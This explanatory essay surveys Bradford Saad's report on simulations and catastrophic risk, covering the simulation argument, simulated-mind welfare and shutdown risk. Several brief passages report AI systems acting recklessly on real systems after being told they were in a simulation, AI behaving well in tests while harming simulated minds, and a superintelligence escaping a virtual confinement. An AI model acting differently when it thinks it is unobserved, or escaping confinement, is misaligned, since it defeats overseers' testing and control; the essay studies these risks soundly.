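# Bradford Saad's "Simulations and Catastrophic Risks": what simulated minds and simulated worlds imply for risk priorities

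## The report and the simulation argument

A computer simulation models a process, such as the weather or the spread of a disease, by calculating how it would unfold. Some simulations also model minds, tracking what large numbers of simulated people believe, choose and do to one another. In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (2023), the philosopher Bradford Saad asks how such simulations could cause or help prevent catastrophes, and what follows if our own universe is a simulation.

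Saad wrote the report intermittently from the summer of 2020 to the spring of 2023. By the end, he was a researcher at Utrecht University and a research fellow at the Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies how moral concern spreads to new kinds of beings. Large language models had just reached the public, and work on AI and catastrophic risk was coming out faster than he could read it, so he released the text on 20 June 2023 as a living document that he might correct or extend but would not try to keep current. The report is a survey that mainly aims to connect work scattered across separate literatures. Saad tried to keep his own contested views out of it, and he leaves the quantitative comparison of risks to others. A reader can draw at least three different priorities from it: governing the simulations we build, guarding against the possibility that someone running our universe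 as a simulation will end it, and running benign simulations because doing so would be evidence that we live in one.

Saad defines a simulation broadly, as any system that someone designs and creates to model other processes. This includes both a program on a server and a living person connected to a virtual world. A large-scale social simulation models at least tens of thousands of minds, some of the thinking within each, and their interactions. The minds need not be conscious. Saad thinks developers could already build crude large-scale social simulations by scaling up strategy games with hundreds of interacting agents, but he is much less sure that anyone could build one with conscious inhabitants.

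Saad counts a risk as catastrophic if it threatens millions of present or future people with significant harm, or threatens something comparably bad. This includes existential risks, which are risks of a catastrophe that would permanently destroy humanity's future potential, and risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. It also includes lesser disasters and harms to digital minds. Improbable catastrophes count, as do those that take generations. Saad defines the term this broadly because he thinks the lesser disasters are more likely and still well worth preventing, and because he suspects that measures against them will be the politically easiest way to reduce the worst risks too.

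The first half of the report concerns simulations that people or AI systems might run. Consciousness matters for some questions about them but not others. A simulation of nuclear winter could teach us how to recover from one even if it contained no conscious minds, but only conscious inhabitants can suffer. The second half concerns the simulation hypothesis, the claim that our universe is itself a simulation. The simulation argument connects the two halves, since its premises are about what civilisations like ours will build and its conclusion is about whether we are probably simulated.

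### Two premises and a head count

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the simulation argument in 2003, and Saad gives a deliberately simple version with two premises. The first, simulation dominance, is that at least a small portion of beings like us will produce so many simulated beings like us that the simulated ones form the majority. This is a broadly empirical claim about computing power and motives. The second, the indifference principle, applies when you have a description of the world that leaves open only which of its inhabitants you are. You should then divide your credence, or degree of belief, evenly among the observers in it who are like you. Together the premises entail that we are probably in a simulation.

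Suppose that one unsimulated civilisation of ten billion people runs nine simulations, each containing a civilisation of the same size. Ninety billion of the hundred billion people are then simulated. If you can't tell from your experience which group you belong to, the principle of indifference implies that your credence in being simulated should be 90%.

That figure assumes that the world is like this. If you instead give even odds to that world and to one with a single unsimulated civilisation and no simulations, your credence in being simulated drops to half of 90%, or 45%. The indifference principle does not settle how to weigh the two worlds. Some philosophers think that your existence favours worlds with more observers, an inference Saad calls number boosting. If you boosted each world in proportion to its population, the crowded one would get odds of ten to one, and your credence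 in being simulated would rise to about 82%. Saad leaves the size of any boost open. He also leaves open who counts as a being like us, though for concreteness he suggests thinking of conscious beings with roughly human-level intelligence.

Bostrom's own conclusion is weaker. He argued in 2003 that at least one of three things is true: humanity will very probably die out before reaching a technologically mature "posthuman" stage; posthuman civilisations are extremely unlikely to run significant numbers of simulations of their own history; or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. One can therefore accept his argument and reject the simulation hypothesis, as Bostrom (2025) stresses in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*. Saad's simulation dominance in effect rules out the first two options, leaving the third.

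Published estimates of the probability that we live in a simulation are modest. Harris (2023), in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, attributes an estimate of about 20% to Bostrom (2005) and one of about 25% to the philosopher David Chalmers (2022). Bostrom now speaks only of a "substantial probability" and declines to give a number, partly because a number would suggest more precision than he has. He sees no very strong evidence for or against any of his three possibilities, so he gives each some probability. The percentages come from this kind of judgement, not from measurement. Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, goes further, with a new argument that we are much more likely to be in a simulation than at the ground level of reality.

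### Objections to simulation dominance

One response to the simulation argument is that civilisations generally die out before they can simulate minds like ours, perhaps because some other technology always arrives first and destroys its inventors. If that is right, and we seem to be on track to create intelligent simulated beings, then something will probably stop us fairly soon. Saad therefore treats this response as a reason to take near-term catastrophic risks more seriously. Conversely, Bostrom notes that if we approached technological maturity with no clear peril in sight, early extinction would look less likely and his other two possibilities more likely.

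Or perhaps civilisations survive and choose not to simulate. Saad infers that such survivors may be very averse to risk, since caution would help explain both their survival and their restraint. He also infers that they would need central control, or a coordination scheme that nearly everyone obeys, because small groups would otherwise run simulations once they became affordable. Harris defends this response, arguing that any civilisation unsure of its own status would fear that creating simulated worlds could get its own world shut down. Bostrom answers on his website *The Simulation Argument* that the restraint would have to be close to universal. Simple arithmetic supports this. If one civilisation in a thousand ran a hundred thousand simulations, simulated civilisations would outnumber unsimulated ones by a hundred to one. Harris anticipates this objection and replies that, unlike states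 facing climate change, each would-be simulator has a selfish reason to hold back whatever the others do. But one reckless group would be enough to break this restraint, so Saad's inference that control would have to be very tight seems sound.

Two papers from 2025 also attack simulation dominance, by arguing that nobody could build the simulations in the first place. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, begins from the physics of information. The surface area of a region limits how many bits the region can hold, and erasing a bit costs a minimum amount of energy. Vazza multiplies the two to price three simulations:

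- The whole visible universe in full detail would take more energy than the universe contains.
- The Earth in full detail would require converting the stellar mass of a typical globular cluster into energy, merely to start.
- A coarser Earth, just fine-grained enough to match our detections of high-energy neutrinos passing through the planet, would need only what the Sun radiates in two minutes to set up. But a black hole serving as the fastest possible computer would take more than a million years to calculate one second of it.

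Bostrom proposed a different kind of simulation, one that only has to look real to its inhabitants. It can leave out the interior of the Earth, or fill in the microscopic world when someone looks. Edge and Brown (2026) replied to Vazza in a published commentary, and their essay *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* makes the same point, that a simulation has to reproduce experience, and physics only where somebody checks it. Vazza considers this variant but holds that once the inhabitants do experiments, keeping their shared experience consistent would quickly become as demanding as simulating a whole planet. Edge and Brown fairly object that he asserts this without showing it, but their own estimate is no better supported. They cite research that puts a human being's information throughput at about ten bits per second, which is the rate at which a person extracts information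 from the senses. It doesn't measure the computation needed to run a brain, or to keep the laboratory records of billions of people consistent with one another.

So Vazza's calculation is strong evidence against complete simulations but only weak evidence against the partial ones that the simulation argument needs. He also allows that a universe with very different physics could simulate ours. That exception helps the simulation hypothesis more than the simulation argument, because the argument's first premise depends on what beings like us could do with physics like ours.

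Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, use Gödel's first incompleteness theorem to argue that the universe cannot be a simulation. The theorem shows that any consistent, mechanically specifiable set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. They apply this to a future theory of quantum gravity and conclude that no algorithm, and therefore no simulation, could capture all physical truth. Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, responds with the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off under a few fixed rules. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary starting pattern will ever settle down, yet an ordinary computer can always work out the next step. A simulator only has to compute each step, without proving where the pattern leads. Redden's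 reply succeeds unless nature performs calculations that no ordinary computer could. Faizal and colleagues do hold that nature is partly non-algorithmic, but the undecidable problems they cite show only that some questions about physical systems have no general method of solution.

### Whether indifference reaches simulated minds

Even if simulations will be plentiful, the indifference principle divides credence only among observers like us, which excludes simulated minds that experience nothing. If simulated minds are never conscious, your own consciousness shows that you are not one of them. There would also be no risk of suffering inside simulations, though simulations could still harm the world outside them.

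*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) sorts the objections to simulated consciousness into four families and sets out what each would have to establish. One familiar objection is that simulated water doesn't make anything wet. Others appeal to biology or thermodynamics. The reply to these is that if some physical structure matters for consciousness, a faithful simulation has to include it, and the objector must specify that structure rather than rely on the word "simulation". This reply is reasonable, but each added structure may increase the computation a simulation needs, and the answer to Vazza depended on simulations needing little. Proponents of the simulation argument can also do without conscious computers. The philosopher Barry Dainton has argued that we might well be living simulated lives even if computers cannot sustain consciousness, and Saad's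 broad definition leaves room for conscious biological brains in virtual worlds.

Cosmology raises a worse difficulty. Some otherwise appealing models predict that chance fluctuations will assemble short-lived "Boltzmann brains" in the same state as yours, with false memories, and that these will vastly outnumber ordinary observers. If you spread your credence evenly over all observers with your experiences, you should conclude that you are almost certainly a Boltzmann brain. Saad points out that Boltzmann brains would outnumber simulated people too, so the principle meant to support the simulation hypothesis would instead favor the hypothesis that you are a Boltzmann brain.

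Bostrom argues that we should reject any cosmological model that fills the universe with Boltzmann brains. Two papers instead object to reasoning from the number of observers, which bears on the simulation argument's second premise. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) holds that observers who start with the right inductive bias, roughly a prior preference for simpler patterns, will draw ordinary conclusions even if they know their universe is full of Boltzmann brains. *Realism about the external world* (2026) is a published debate in which one side similarly proposes that induction from your present state determines what you should expect next, however many Boltzmann brains exist. The other side replies that the probabilities of passing from one observer's state to another are not well defined. If induction does take priority over counting, then the number of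 simulated people is also much weaker evidence that we are simulated.

Critics had earlier complained that the simulation argument undermines its own evidence. The empirical case for simulation dominance comes from observing our world, and if our world is a simulation, those observations may reveal little about the computers outside it. Birch (2013), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, objects that Bostrom trusts our evidence about the physical limits of computation while doubting our evidence about ourselves. Bostrom replies that at least one of his three possibilities holds whether or not we are in a simulation. If we are, the third is true. If we are not, our evidence about computing is sound and the original reasoning goes through.

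Saad answers with the example of pilots and mountain climbers, who can suffer from hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs judgement. A climber who reasons "I am probably hypoxic" casts doubt on that reasoning, but it would still be foolish to ignore the possibility. Saad concludes that we cannot dismiss a hypothesis merely because believing it undercuts the evidence for it. He adds that any instability applies equally to denying the simulation hypothesis, and that one could restate the argument for "stable" simulations, which resemble the outside world closely enough for their inhabitants to reason reliably about it.

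The hypoxia case shows that self-undermining reasoning can deserve attention, but it is less clear that the case rescues this reasoning. A pilot learned about hypoxia on the ground, with a working brain, and can read an altimeter, whereas nobody has examined our universe from outside. Restating the argument in terms of stable simulations seems the better defence, though it requires a reason to expect stable simulations to be common.

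Schwarz (2026), in *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, turns the complaint into an attack on the indifference principle. He starts with Boltzmann brains. What we know from physics includes the fact that we live on a planet, which is false if we are Boltzmann brains, so the probability of our physics given that we are Boltzmann brains is zero. Yet the indifference principle implies that, given our physics, we are very probably Boltzmann brains. Both can hold only if our physics deserves almost no credence. Schwarz rejects indifference rather than physics, and he thinks the simulation argument fails for the same reason. In the example with ten civilisations, he would put nearly all his credence on the single unsimulated one. Bostrom's argument by cases does not answer this objection, because its second case relies on the indifference principle.

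How far Schwarz's reasoning carries over depends on whether the simulation hypothesis is sceptical, like the hypothesis that life is a dream. Saad denies that it is. Sceptics usually appeal to a mere possibility, whereas the simulation argument offers broadly empirical grounds for a positive conclusion. He suggests that this conclusion concerns the universe's origin and underlying nature. Few people think that belief in a creator makes tables and trees unreal, and some physicists already posit computation beneath the observable world. If Saad is right, one can refuse to apply indifference to Boltzmann brains, because doing so leads to scepticism, but still apply it to simulated people.

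Schwarz concedes that if trees in a simulation are real trees, as Chalmers holds, then believing the simulation hypothesis on empirical grounds need not be incoherent. He still gives the hypothesis very little credence because it adds a layer of reality that we have no access to, and he compares it to a café full of undetectable angels. The comparison is unfair to anyone who accepts simulation dominance, because they expect civilisations like ours to create vast numbers of simulations, and no similar forecast supports the angels. Readers who still agree with Schwarz can discount the second half of Saad's report. The first half, on the simulations that people and AI systems may build, does not depend on whether our own universe is a simulation.

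## The case for governing the simulations we build

Saad thinks it more than 90% likely that people will run thousands of large-scale social simulations within the next century, for research, entertainment or profit, unless a catastrophe or strict regulation halts technological progress. He expects most of them to contain no conscious minds. He sees about a 60% chance that large-scale simulations with conscious minds will become feasible in that time. If they do, he sees about a 60% chance that people will run them widely (at least thousands of them) on purpose, about a 40% chance that people will run them widely without believing that anyone inside is conscious, and about a 25% chance that nobody will run them widely.

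The last three figures add up to more than 100% because people could run some simulations knowingly and others unwittingly. Multiplying by the 60% chance of feasibility gives a 45% overall chance that people widely run simulations with conscious minds. The chance that they do so on purpose is 36% and the chance that they do so unwittingly is 24%, including a 15% chance that they do both. Saad does not expect a ban to prevent such simulations. Of the 25% he gives to restraint, only about 5 points come from a ban that humans enforce everywhere, and about 15 come from humans losing control to artificial agents that choose not to run them.

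These are one philosopher's judgements, and later forecasts offer only a loose check on them. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such systems are possible in principle, and a 20% chance that they will exist by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. The last figure is close to the earlier 60%, but a single conscious program would count in the survey, whereas the earlier estimate concerns whole simulated societies. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably over-represents people who take digital minds seriously.

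The survey is more useful on intention. Respondents estimated what share of the digital minds in existence ten years after the first one would have been created on purpose by humans. The median answer was 37%, but answers clustered near 0%, 50% and 100%. Some respondents expected consciousness to arise as a by-product of making systems more capable, which supports taking seriously the possibility that people will create digital minds without knowing it.

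Other surveys give mixed results. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), a proposal for measuring how prepared countries are for sentient AI, cites a survey of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public, whose median estimates of the chance of AI with subjective experience by 2034 were 25 to 30%. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), which is sceptical about present systems, reports a survey by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers that was mainly about consciousness in infants. Of its respondents, 6% said that some current AI systems are conscious and 39% said that some future ones will be. Respondents could not answer "unsure", so an unknown number of the other 61% were undecided.

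Shiller's *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) counts AI systems with observable traits, such as stable goals, a consistent personality and an ability to learn, to avoid the question of consciousness. His median forecast is about 250 million of these systems in 2035 and 1.3 billion in 2050. The mean for 2050 is nine times higher because a few unlikely scenarios produce enormous populations. "Simulants", his word for digital minds that live inside simulated worlds, matter mostly in those scenarios, so anyone who planned only for the median future would overlook them. He calls simulants highly speculative because they serve no obvious need, but they could be the largest group, since their numbers don't depend on how many human users want a companion or an assistant.

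### Simulated societies today

In 2023 Saad cited a study by Park and colleagues with 25 agents, each a character that a language model plays using a memory and plans. The number of agents in such simulations has since grown quickly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes AgentSociety, in which more than 10,000 agents travel, work and shop in a simulated city, and OASIS, which supports up to a million agents, though not all of them are active at once. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, Guan, He and colleagues (2025) present Light Society, a system that simulates a thousand times as many agents as OASIS supports.

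Most of Light Society's billion agents are very simple. Each has a demographic profile, drawn from a pool of 10,000 based on a real survey, and one of three opinions (agree, disagree or neutral) on a statement such as "The Earth is flat". Guan and colleagues trained a small neural network to imitate how a language model playing these characters would change its opinion, and used it in place of most calls to the language model. AgentSociety plausibly counts as a large-scale social simulation in Saad's sense. Light Society has more than enough agents, but there is very little thinking in it. Two other projects, *S²-MAS* (2026) and *MatrAIx* (2026), advertise 500 million personas and 8.3 billion persona agents respectively. A persona is a stored profile, so we can't infer from a count of personas how many agents ever ran together.

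Agents that imitate particular people can be fairly accurate. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) describes agents based on interviews with 1,052 people. The agents matched these people's survey answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Matching survey answers is still a long way from reproducing how someone thinks or how a society behaves. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) questions the assumptions behind using such agents in place of people. Light Society gives one reason for doubt, because in a game where players decide how much money to entrust to a stranger, the average amount depended on which language model was used, although the differences between social classes stayed much the same.

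### How a simulation could itself be a catastrophe

Researchers would have the most respectable motive for running a catastrophic simulation, meaning one that itself contains a catastrophic amount of suffering or other harm. To learn how often a type of crisis ends in nuclear war, they would need many runs, each with a population living through the crisis. Safety tests that put conscious AI systems through huge numbers of hostile situations could also cause suffering on this scale. Researchers might not be able to tell from their results that anyone had suffered, because they would be recording wars, deaths and test scores. Saad adds that such research could mislead us about real risks. He also has a separate, stranger worry that simulating catastrophes would be bad news about our own future.

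Players of games such as *StarCraft II* and *Civilization* send dozens of characters to their deaths in a typical round. These characters presumably feel nothing. But a studio competing to make its characters more lifelike could eventually give them experiences, perhaps without knowing it, and the game might look the same to players.

Employers would want simulated workers because they would be cheap. In one of Saad's illustrative scenarios, set in 2090, emulations of human brains do most of the world's work. They live in virtual environments, which are cheaper and safer than robot bodies. Saad worries that such workers might be most productive in a state of anxious, extreme focus, and that an employer who measured only output would see nothing wrong. Some countries in the scenario ban virtual labour, but investment moves to those that do not, and opposition eventually fades. Respondents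 to Caviola and Saad's survey were more hopeful. Most expected the overall welfare of digital minds to be neutral or positive, while 20% expected it to be negative. One reason for optimism was that happier systems may work better and sell better. Nobody knows whether anxious or happy workers would be more profitable, and a great deal of suffering could result if anxious ones are.

Some simulators would cause harm deliberately. A manipulative agent could threaten to move uncooperative digital minds into terrible simulations, and might run a few to make the threat credible. It could hide these simulations from everyone except the minds it was threatening. Malevolent people, who value others' suffering for its own sake, can create few new victims now, and biology limits how much each victim can suffer. Computers might remove both limits. They would also make the abuse easier to hide, because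 a vast simulation could fit in a small space or run on machines that outsiders cannot inspect.

The last route is through the reasoning of a superintelligent AI system. Such a system could run detailed models of whole societies to predict what people will do or to compare plans, which would be useful for almost any goal. If the modelled people were conscious, they could suffer in enormous numbers as a side effect. Watching how the system treated real people would not reveal the problem, because it might behave well in every test and still be indifferent to minds inside its own computations, wrongly classify them as unconscious, or mistake their pain for pleasure. Saad compares the last error to an accident at OpenAI, where a flipped sign caused a training run to steer the language model GPT-2 towards negative text while its developers slept.

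### What simulations could prevent

Simulations already help researchers study catastrophes. Xia and colleagues (2022) used them to estimate that a large nuclear war between the United States and Russia would kill five billion people, taking account of the effect on the world's food supply. Saad suggests that researchers could also use social simulations to run many variations of the twenty-first century and count the nuclear wars, or to introduce a new technology into a simulated civilisation and see whether the technology destroys it. They could also study how moral and political values spread, and whether a society can become permanently stuck with bad ones.

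Simulations could also replace harmful experiments. Doctors sometimes test vaccines by deliberately infecting volunteers, and ethical objections can delay or prevent these trials. Using simulated patients without consciousness would remove the objection and could speed up the response to a new disease. They could take the place of laboratory animals too. Immersive simulations, in which a real person enters a virtual world, already train pilots, firefighters and nuclear workers. Saad proposes using them to prepare for larger disasters, and to make voters and politicians take catastrophic risks more seriously by letting them experience a simulated catastrophe. He concedes that a realistic version might traumatise people, and that nobody knows how well it would work.

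Saad's most ambitious proposal concerns putting digital minds in refuges, protected facilities whose occupants would rebuild civilisation after a disaster. Digital minds could wait underground or away from Earth even if a war or pandemic had left the surface uninhabitable for humans. Their refuges could also be smaller, cheaper and easier to hide than human ones. But if the digital minds were not conscious, they might build a flourishing machine civilisation in which nobody experienced anything, which Saad thinks would arguably be as bad as extinction. If we cannot settle in time whether they are conscious, he suggests that they should rebuild a civilisation in which humans have an important role.

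A refuge of this kind works best if its occupants are conscious, whereas a medical trial needs subjects who are not. Social research poses a worse difficulty, because the features that make a simulation informative may also make it cruel. A model of crop failure after a nuclear war needs no minds, but a model of how frightened people act when food runs out needs characters who behave like them. The most faithful version would use whole brain emulations, which are computer models that reproduce the workings of particular brains closely enough to behave as they would. If an emulation's inner workings closely resembled those of a terrified person, we would have strong reason to think it was terrified.

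Light Society suggests that this conflict is milder for some questions than for others. Guan and colleagues replaced none, some or all of the language-model calls in a population of 10,000 with their small network, and the overall trends in opinion stayed much the same. Research on large populations may therefore not need detailed simulated individuals. However, the network learned from a language model's answers, so someone had to run the more detailed characters first, and the test compared the network with the language model rather than with real people. A sensible rule would be for researchers to use the simplest minds that can answer their question, though this would help little with questions about how individuals reason under extreme stress.

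### Misuse and early regulation

Misuse of simulations could also cause catastrophes in the outside world. In preparation for a conference, a drug-discovery company set its software to look for toxic molecules, and within six hours it had a list of 40,000 predicted to be highly toxic. Its researchers had worked in the field for decades without giving much thought to misuse. Saad uses the case to show how easily well-meaning people overlook the harmful uses of their own tools, and he expects social simulations to be open to misuse too. War games can help an attacker as well as a defender, and research on how values spread could help a dictatorship make its own values permanent. The opinion experiments in Light Society are an early example of research that could be misused, since they tested how changing the views of well-connected agents shifts the rest of the population, which would interest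 propagandists.

The danger grows with the number of users, even if almost all of them are careful. If ten thousand users each had an independent one in ten thousand chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%. No single user would have much reason to stop, especially if their career depended on the next simulation. Saad also points out that open-science norms help dangerous tools spread, and that we seldom hold researchers responsible for what others do with their work.

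Developers also use simulated environments to test AI systems before release. Saad hoped that a system unsure whether it was still in a test would keep behaving well, but Anthropic's September 2026 account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, describes models acting recklessly on real systems after being told they were in a simulation.

Saad argues that even a superintelligent AI would have reason to run simulations, in reply to the objection that regulating research simulations is pointless if such AI will soon make them obsolete. Because its computing power would be limited, it could not calculate a society's future exactly from the laws of physics. It would need approximations, and simulations are good ones. This reply is strong, and it implies that AI progress could increase the number of simulations and that rules written only for human researchers would miss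 some of the most important simulators.

Saad therefore wants governance of dangerous uses to begin early. Engineers can do little to secure technologies that nobody has invented, and regulation will become harder once powerful organisations depend on them. He also argues for research on tests for consciousness, which could help us decide which simulations to avoid and which refuges are worth building. Digital systems would be convenient subjects because researchers can copy them exactly and observe their inner workings. But this research could itself create suffering minds, so it would need ethical limits. Saad leaves open which rules would prevent catastrophic simulations in games, research, war and the economy, when to press for them, and what we would owe simulated minds besides freedom from suffering.

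### Treating digital minds well

In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) show how hard it could be to protect people from AI systems without wronging the systems. They imagine Emma, an emulation that a company creates from brain scans of thousands of volunteers. To make sure Emma shares human values, the company keeps her in virtual environments and repeatedly tricks her into thinking she has escaped. When she makes a bad choice, it erases her memory, adjusts her mind and tests her again. It induces stress and fear whenever she has unwanted thoughts, until she stops having them. Copies of Emma then go through about ten billion subjective years of further testing.

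Doing this to a human being would plainly be wrong, and by the time Emma is released, the evidence in the story indicates that she is conscious. Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs that developers could easily commit in aligning such a system, and argue that developers would have to avoid all ten. They conclude that we should delay creating systems like Emma until we have resolved these problems, though they admit that this may be unrealistic. They don't claim that ethical alignment is impossible or recommend releasing Emma untested. Their argument complicates the 2023 report's recommendation to use nested simulations for safety testing, including punishments and rewards that arrive after unpredictable delays. If the system being tested is conscious, that method relies on deceiving and possibly hurting it.

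In 2025 Caviola and Saad knew of no government or international body with a plan for digital minds, and they noted that the European Union's AI Act does not mention them. Among the leading AI companies they found one exception, Anthropic, which had begun a research programme on the welfare of its models and published welfare assessments. That work does not cover the game studios and research groups that might run simulated populations. The survey also asked about a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040, and respondents leaned slightly in favour. Supporters said it would allow time to prepare, while opponents feared it would only delay the first digital minds until more was at stake.

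If computers can never be conscious, all this effort would do nothing for the simulated minds themselves. The usual reply is that we don't know whether they can be. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), an early attempt to assess the evidence using probabilities, finds that the evidence against consciousness in language models is not decisive, and notes that even a modest chance of consciousness may justify precautions. If a simulation contained ten million apparently suffering people, and there were a 5% chance that they were conscious, the expected number of victims would be half a million.

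The same kind of calculation applies to the benefits we would lose by banning simulations. Even a small chance of preventing a pandemic gives a simulation great expected value, and if its subjects feel nothing, banning it would give up that chance to save lives without protecting anyone. Uncertainty is therefore a good reason to take precautions that sacrifice little, such as developing tests for consciousness and using simpler simulated minds where they will do. The case for banning useful simulations is much weaker as long as their subjects are unlikely to be conscious.

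## The case for taking shutdown of our own universe seriously

If our universe is a simulation, whoever runs it could end it at any moment. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, ranked such a shutdown third among the sudden disasters most likely to wipe out intelligent life on Earth, below nanotechnology misuse and nuclear war and above badly programmed superintelligence. He offered the ranking only as a basis for discussion, but he thought it would be dishonest to leave shutdown off the list until someone refuted the simulation argument. Shutdown was also one of the few serious risks on the list that might be unrelated to human activity, since the simulators could have their own reasons for it.

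The philosopher Preston Greene, in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, later examined how our own research might cause a shutdown. Saad draws on this work to list six possible triggers and adds that the risk could affect our priorities even if we can do nothing about it.

### Six possible triggers

Programmers often make a program halt before it exhausts the computer it runs on. Simulators with limited computing power would have reason to do the same, so very heavy computation on our part might end the simulation. This suggests restraint, especially in running detailed simulations of our own. Greene explains that these differ from other heavy computation, such as an enormous computer proving theorems, which needs a bounded and predictable amount of computing power. Simulated civilisations can run simulations whose inhabitants run more, so the demand on the outermost computer has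 no upper limit. If every civilisation ran a million simulations, the sixteenth level down would contain 10⁹⁶ of them, more than the number of bits in some estimates of what our universe could store. Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, rank overload as the most likely of ten causes of shutdown.

Simulators might also shut down our universe because they object morally to what happens in it. Since a shutdown would kill everyone, they would presumably do so only to stop something terrible, such as extreme suffering. This scenario assumes that they care about us and would not choose a gentler remedy. It gives us another reason to prevent suffering. It also implies that extinction is more likely than we would otherwise think, and a future of vast suffering less likely, because the simulators would respond to such suffering with a shutdown.

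Our simulators might also worry that a superintelligent AI could escape the simulation, since AI safety researchers themselves do not know whether anyone could confine such a system to a virtual environment. If so, they might end the simulation when a superintelligence appeared or looked likely, and we would be safer not building one. Saad points out that superintelligence could also reduce other catastrophic risks, and perhaps even the risk of shutdown.

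If the simulators want entertainment or research data, they might end the simulation when we stop providing it. The economist Robin Hanson therefore advised people in 2001 who might be simulated to be entertaining and praiseworthy, and to keep the famous people around them happy. If we are in a game, the simulation might end when somebody wins. That would be a reason to avoid winning, but we don't know what would count as a win.

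The last trigger for shutdown is discovering that we are simulated. If the simulators want to observe people who don't know they are simulated, they might shut down the simulation once we found out, which would give us a reason not to investigate.

### Greene's argument and the replies to it

Greene begins with Margaret, a computer scientist who can run millions of simulations of her own past. The simulated Margarets cannot tell that they are simulated. To prevent an endless series of simulations within simulations, the program terminates any simulation in which Margaret decides to run it. She would love to see the results, but if she decides to run the program, her simulated counterparts, who have the same reasons, will probably decide to run it too. Almost everyone in her position would then be in a simulation that is about to be terminated.

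Greene assigns running the program a value of 1 if Margaret is unsimulated and −1 if she is simulated, and refraining a value of 0. Evidential decision theory favors the act that is the best evidence of a good outcome, which here is refraining. Causal decision theory favors the act that tends to cause the best results, but its recommendation here is unstable, because running the program looks more dangerous the surer she is that she will run it, and safer the surer she is that she will refrain. Greene concludes that she should refrain, and that she had little reason to write the program. If she expects to refrain, she can also infer that she is probably not simulated, since an unsimulated Margaret would have refrained for the same reasons.

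We do not know that running simulations of our ancestors would end our world, but Greene replies that scientists rightly refuse to run an experiment unless the chance that it will destroy us is exceedingly small. If physicists had found even a 0.001% chance that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a catastrophe, only extreme benefits could have justified switching it on. The step from Margaret to us is a weaker point in the argument. It assumes that running such simulations would make it more likely that we are in one, but Thomas denies that this must be so.

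Greene applies similar reasoning to experiments that test whether we are simulated. Physicists have proposed looking at high-energy cosmic rays for signs that space is a grid. Turchin and colleagues describe another test, which compared memory errors in a computer above ground with those in a shielded bunker. If radiation hitting the simulators' hardware caused the errors, the bunker should have made no difference, but the error rate was lower there. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to detect other civilisations, includes glitches and rounding errors in the laws of physics among the possible signs of a simulation.

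Greene compares experiments that test whether we live in a simulation to checking whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette. A negative result would be weak evidence that we are not simulated, because a good simulation would produce one too. A positive result could change the course of history and make the simulation useless to anyone studying how an unsimulated society develops. Critics often compare this argument to Pascal's Wager, which holds that even a slim chance of an infinite reward justifies belief in God. Greene answers that he relies on finite harms and ordinary probabilities. That is a fair answer, but it makes his case depend on how likely simulators are to end the simulation in response to a discovery.

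Braddon-Mitchell and Latham (2024), in *Ancestor simulations and the Dangers of Simulation Probes*, think it very unlikely that simulators would shut down our world because we discovered that it was simulated. Simulators who suspect that they are simulated themselves would want to know what happens when a society finds out. Those interested in ordinary history would lose little, because people would still face wars and climate change, and many already believe that someone created the world. Our reaction could also show how an unsimulated society would respond if a faulty experiment convinced it that it was simulated. Braddon-Mitchell and Latham add that caution does not settle whether we should investigate, since simulators might equally shut down a world that seemed unlikely ever to make the discovery.

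In *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander answers a version of the argument that Greene published in *The New York Times*. He argues that simulators attentive enough to notice our discovery would also have noticed the experiment coming, and could fake the result. They would probably have seen other simulated civilisations try the same thing. Greene objects to tampering in general because altering a simulation can spoil it for research. But faking a negative result would keep our history closer to that of an unsimulated world, where the experiment would find nothing. Alexander's reply therefore holds even if Greene's general objection is right, and together with Braddon-Mitchell and Latham's reply it leaves little reason to avoid these experiments.

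Alexander takes the risk from heavy computation more seriously, but expects we will have superintelligent advisers by the time it matters. That is less reassuring if creating those advisers would itself trigger a shutdown.

### Whether shutdown risk weakens the case for the far future

Many people who work on existential risk give priority to the far future because it could contain vastly more lives than the present. Saad argues that shutdown risk weakens this case even if we cannot reduce the risk. A small, constant annual chance of shutdown compounds, so it removes much more expected value from the distant future than from the near future. If the chance is 0.1% a year, we would expect to last about 1,000 years, and the chance of lasting 10,000 years is about one in 22,000.

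That calculation assumes that the risk remains 0.1% however long we survive. Suppose instead that we are only 20% likely to be simulated, the estimate that *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* attributes to Bostrom, and that the 0.1% risk applies only if we are. The chance of escaping shutdown for 10,000 years is then about 80%, because a simulation would almost certainly be shut down within that time, but we are 80% likely not to be in one.

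The difference arises mainly because survival is evidence that we are not simulated. After 1,000 years without a shutdown, the probability that we are simulated would fall from 20% to about 8%, and the yearly risk would fall with it. The lower overall risk in the first year of this second case, 0.02%, explains only a small part of the difference, since a constant risk of 0.02% a year would leave a 13.5% chance of lasting 10,000 years.

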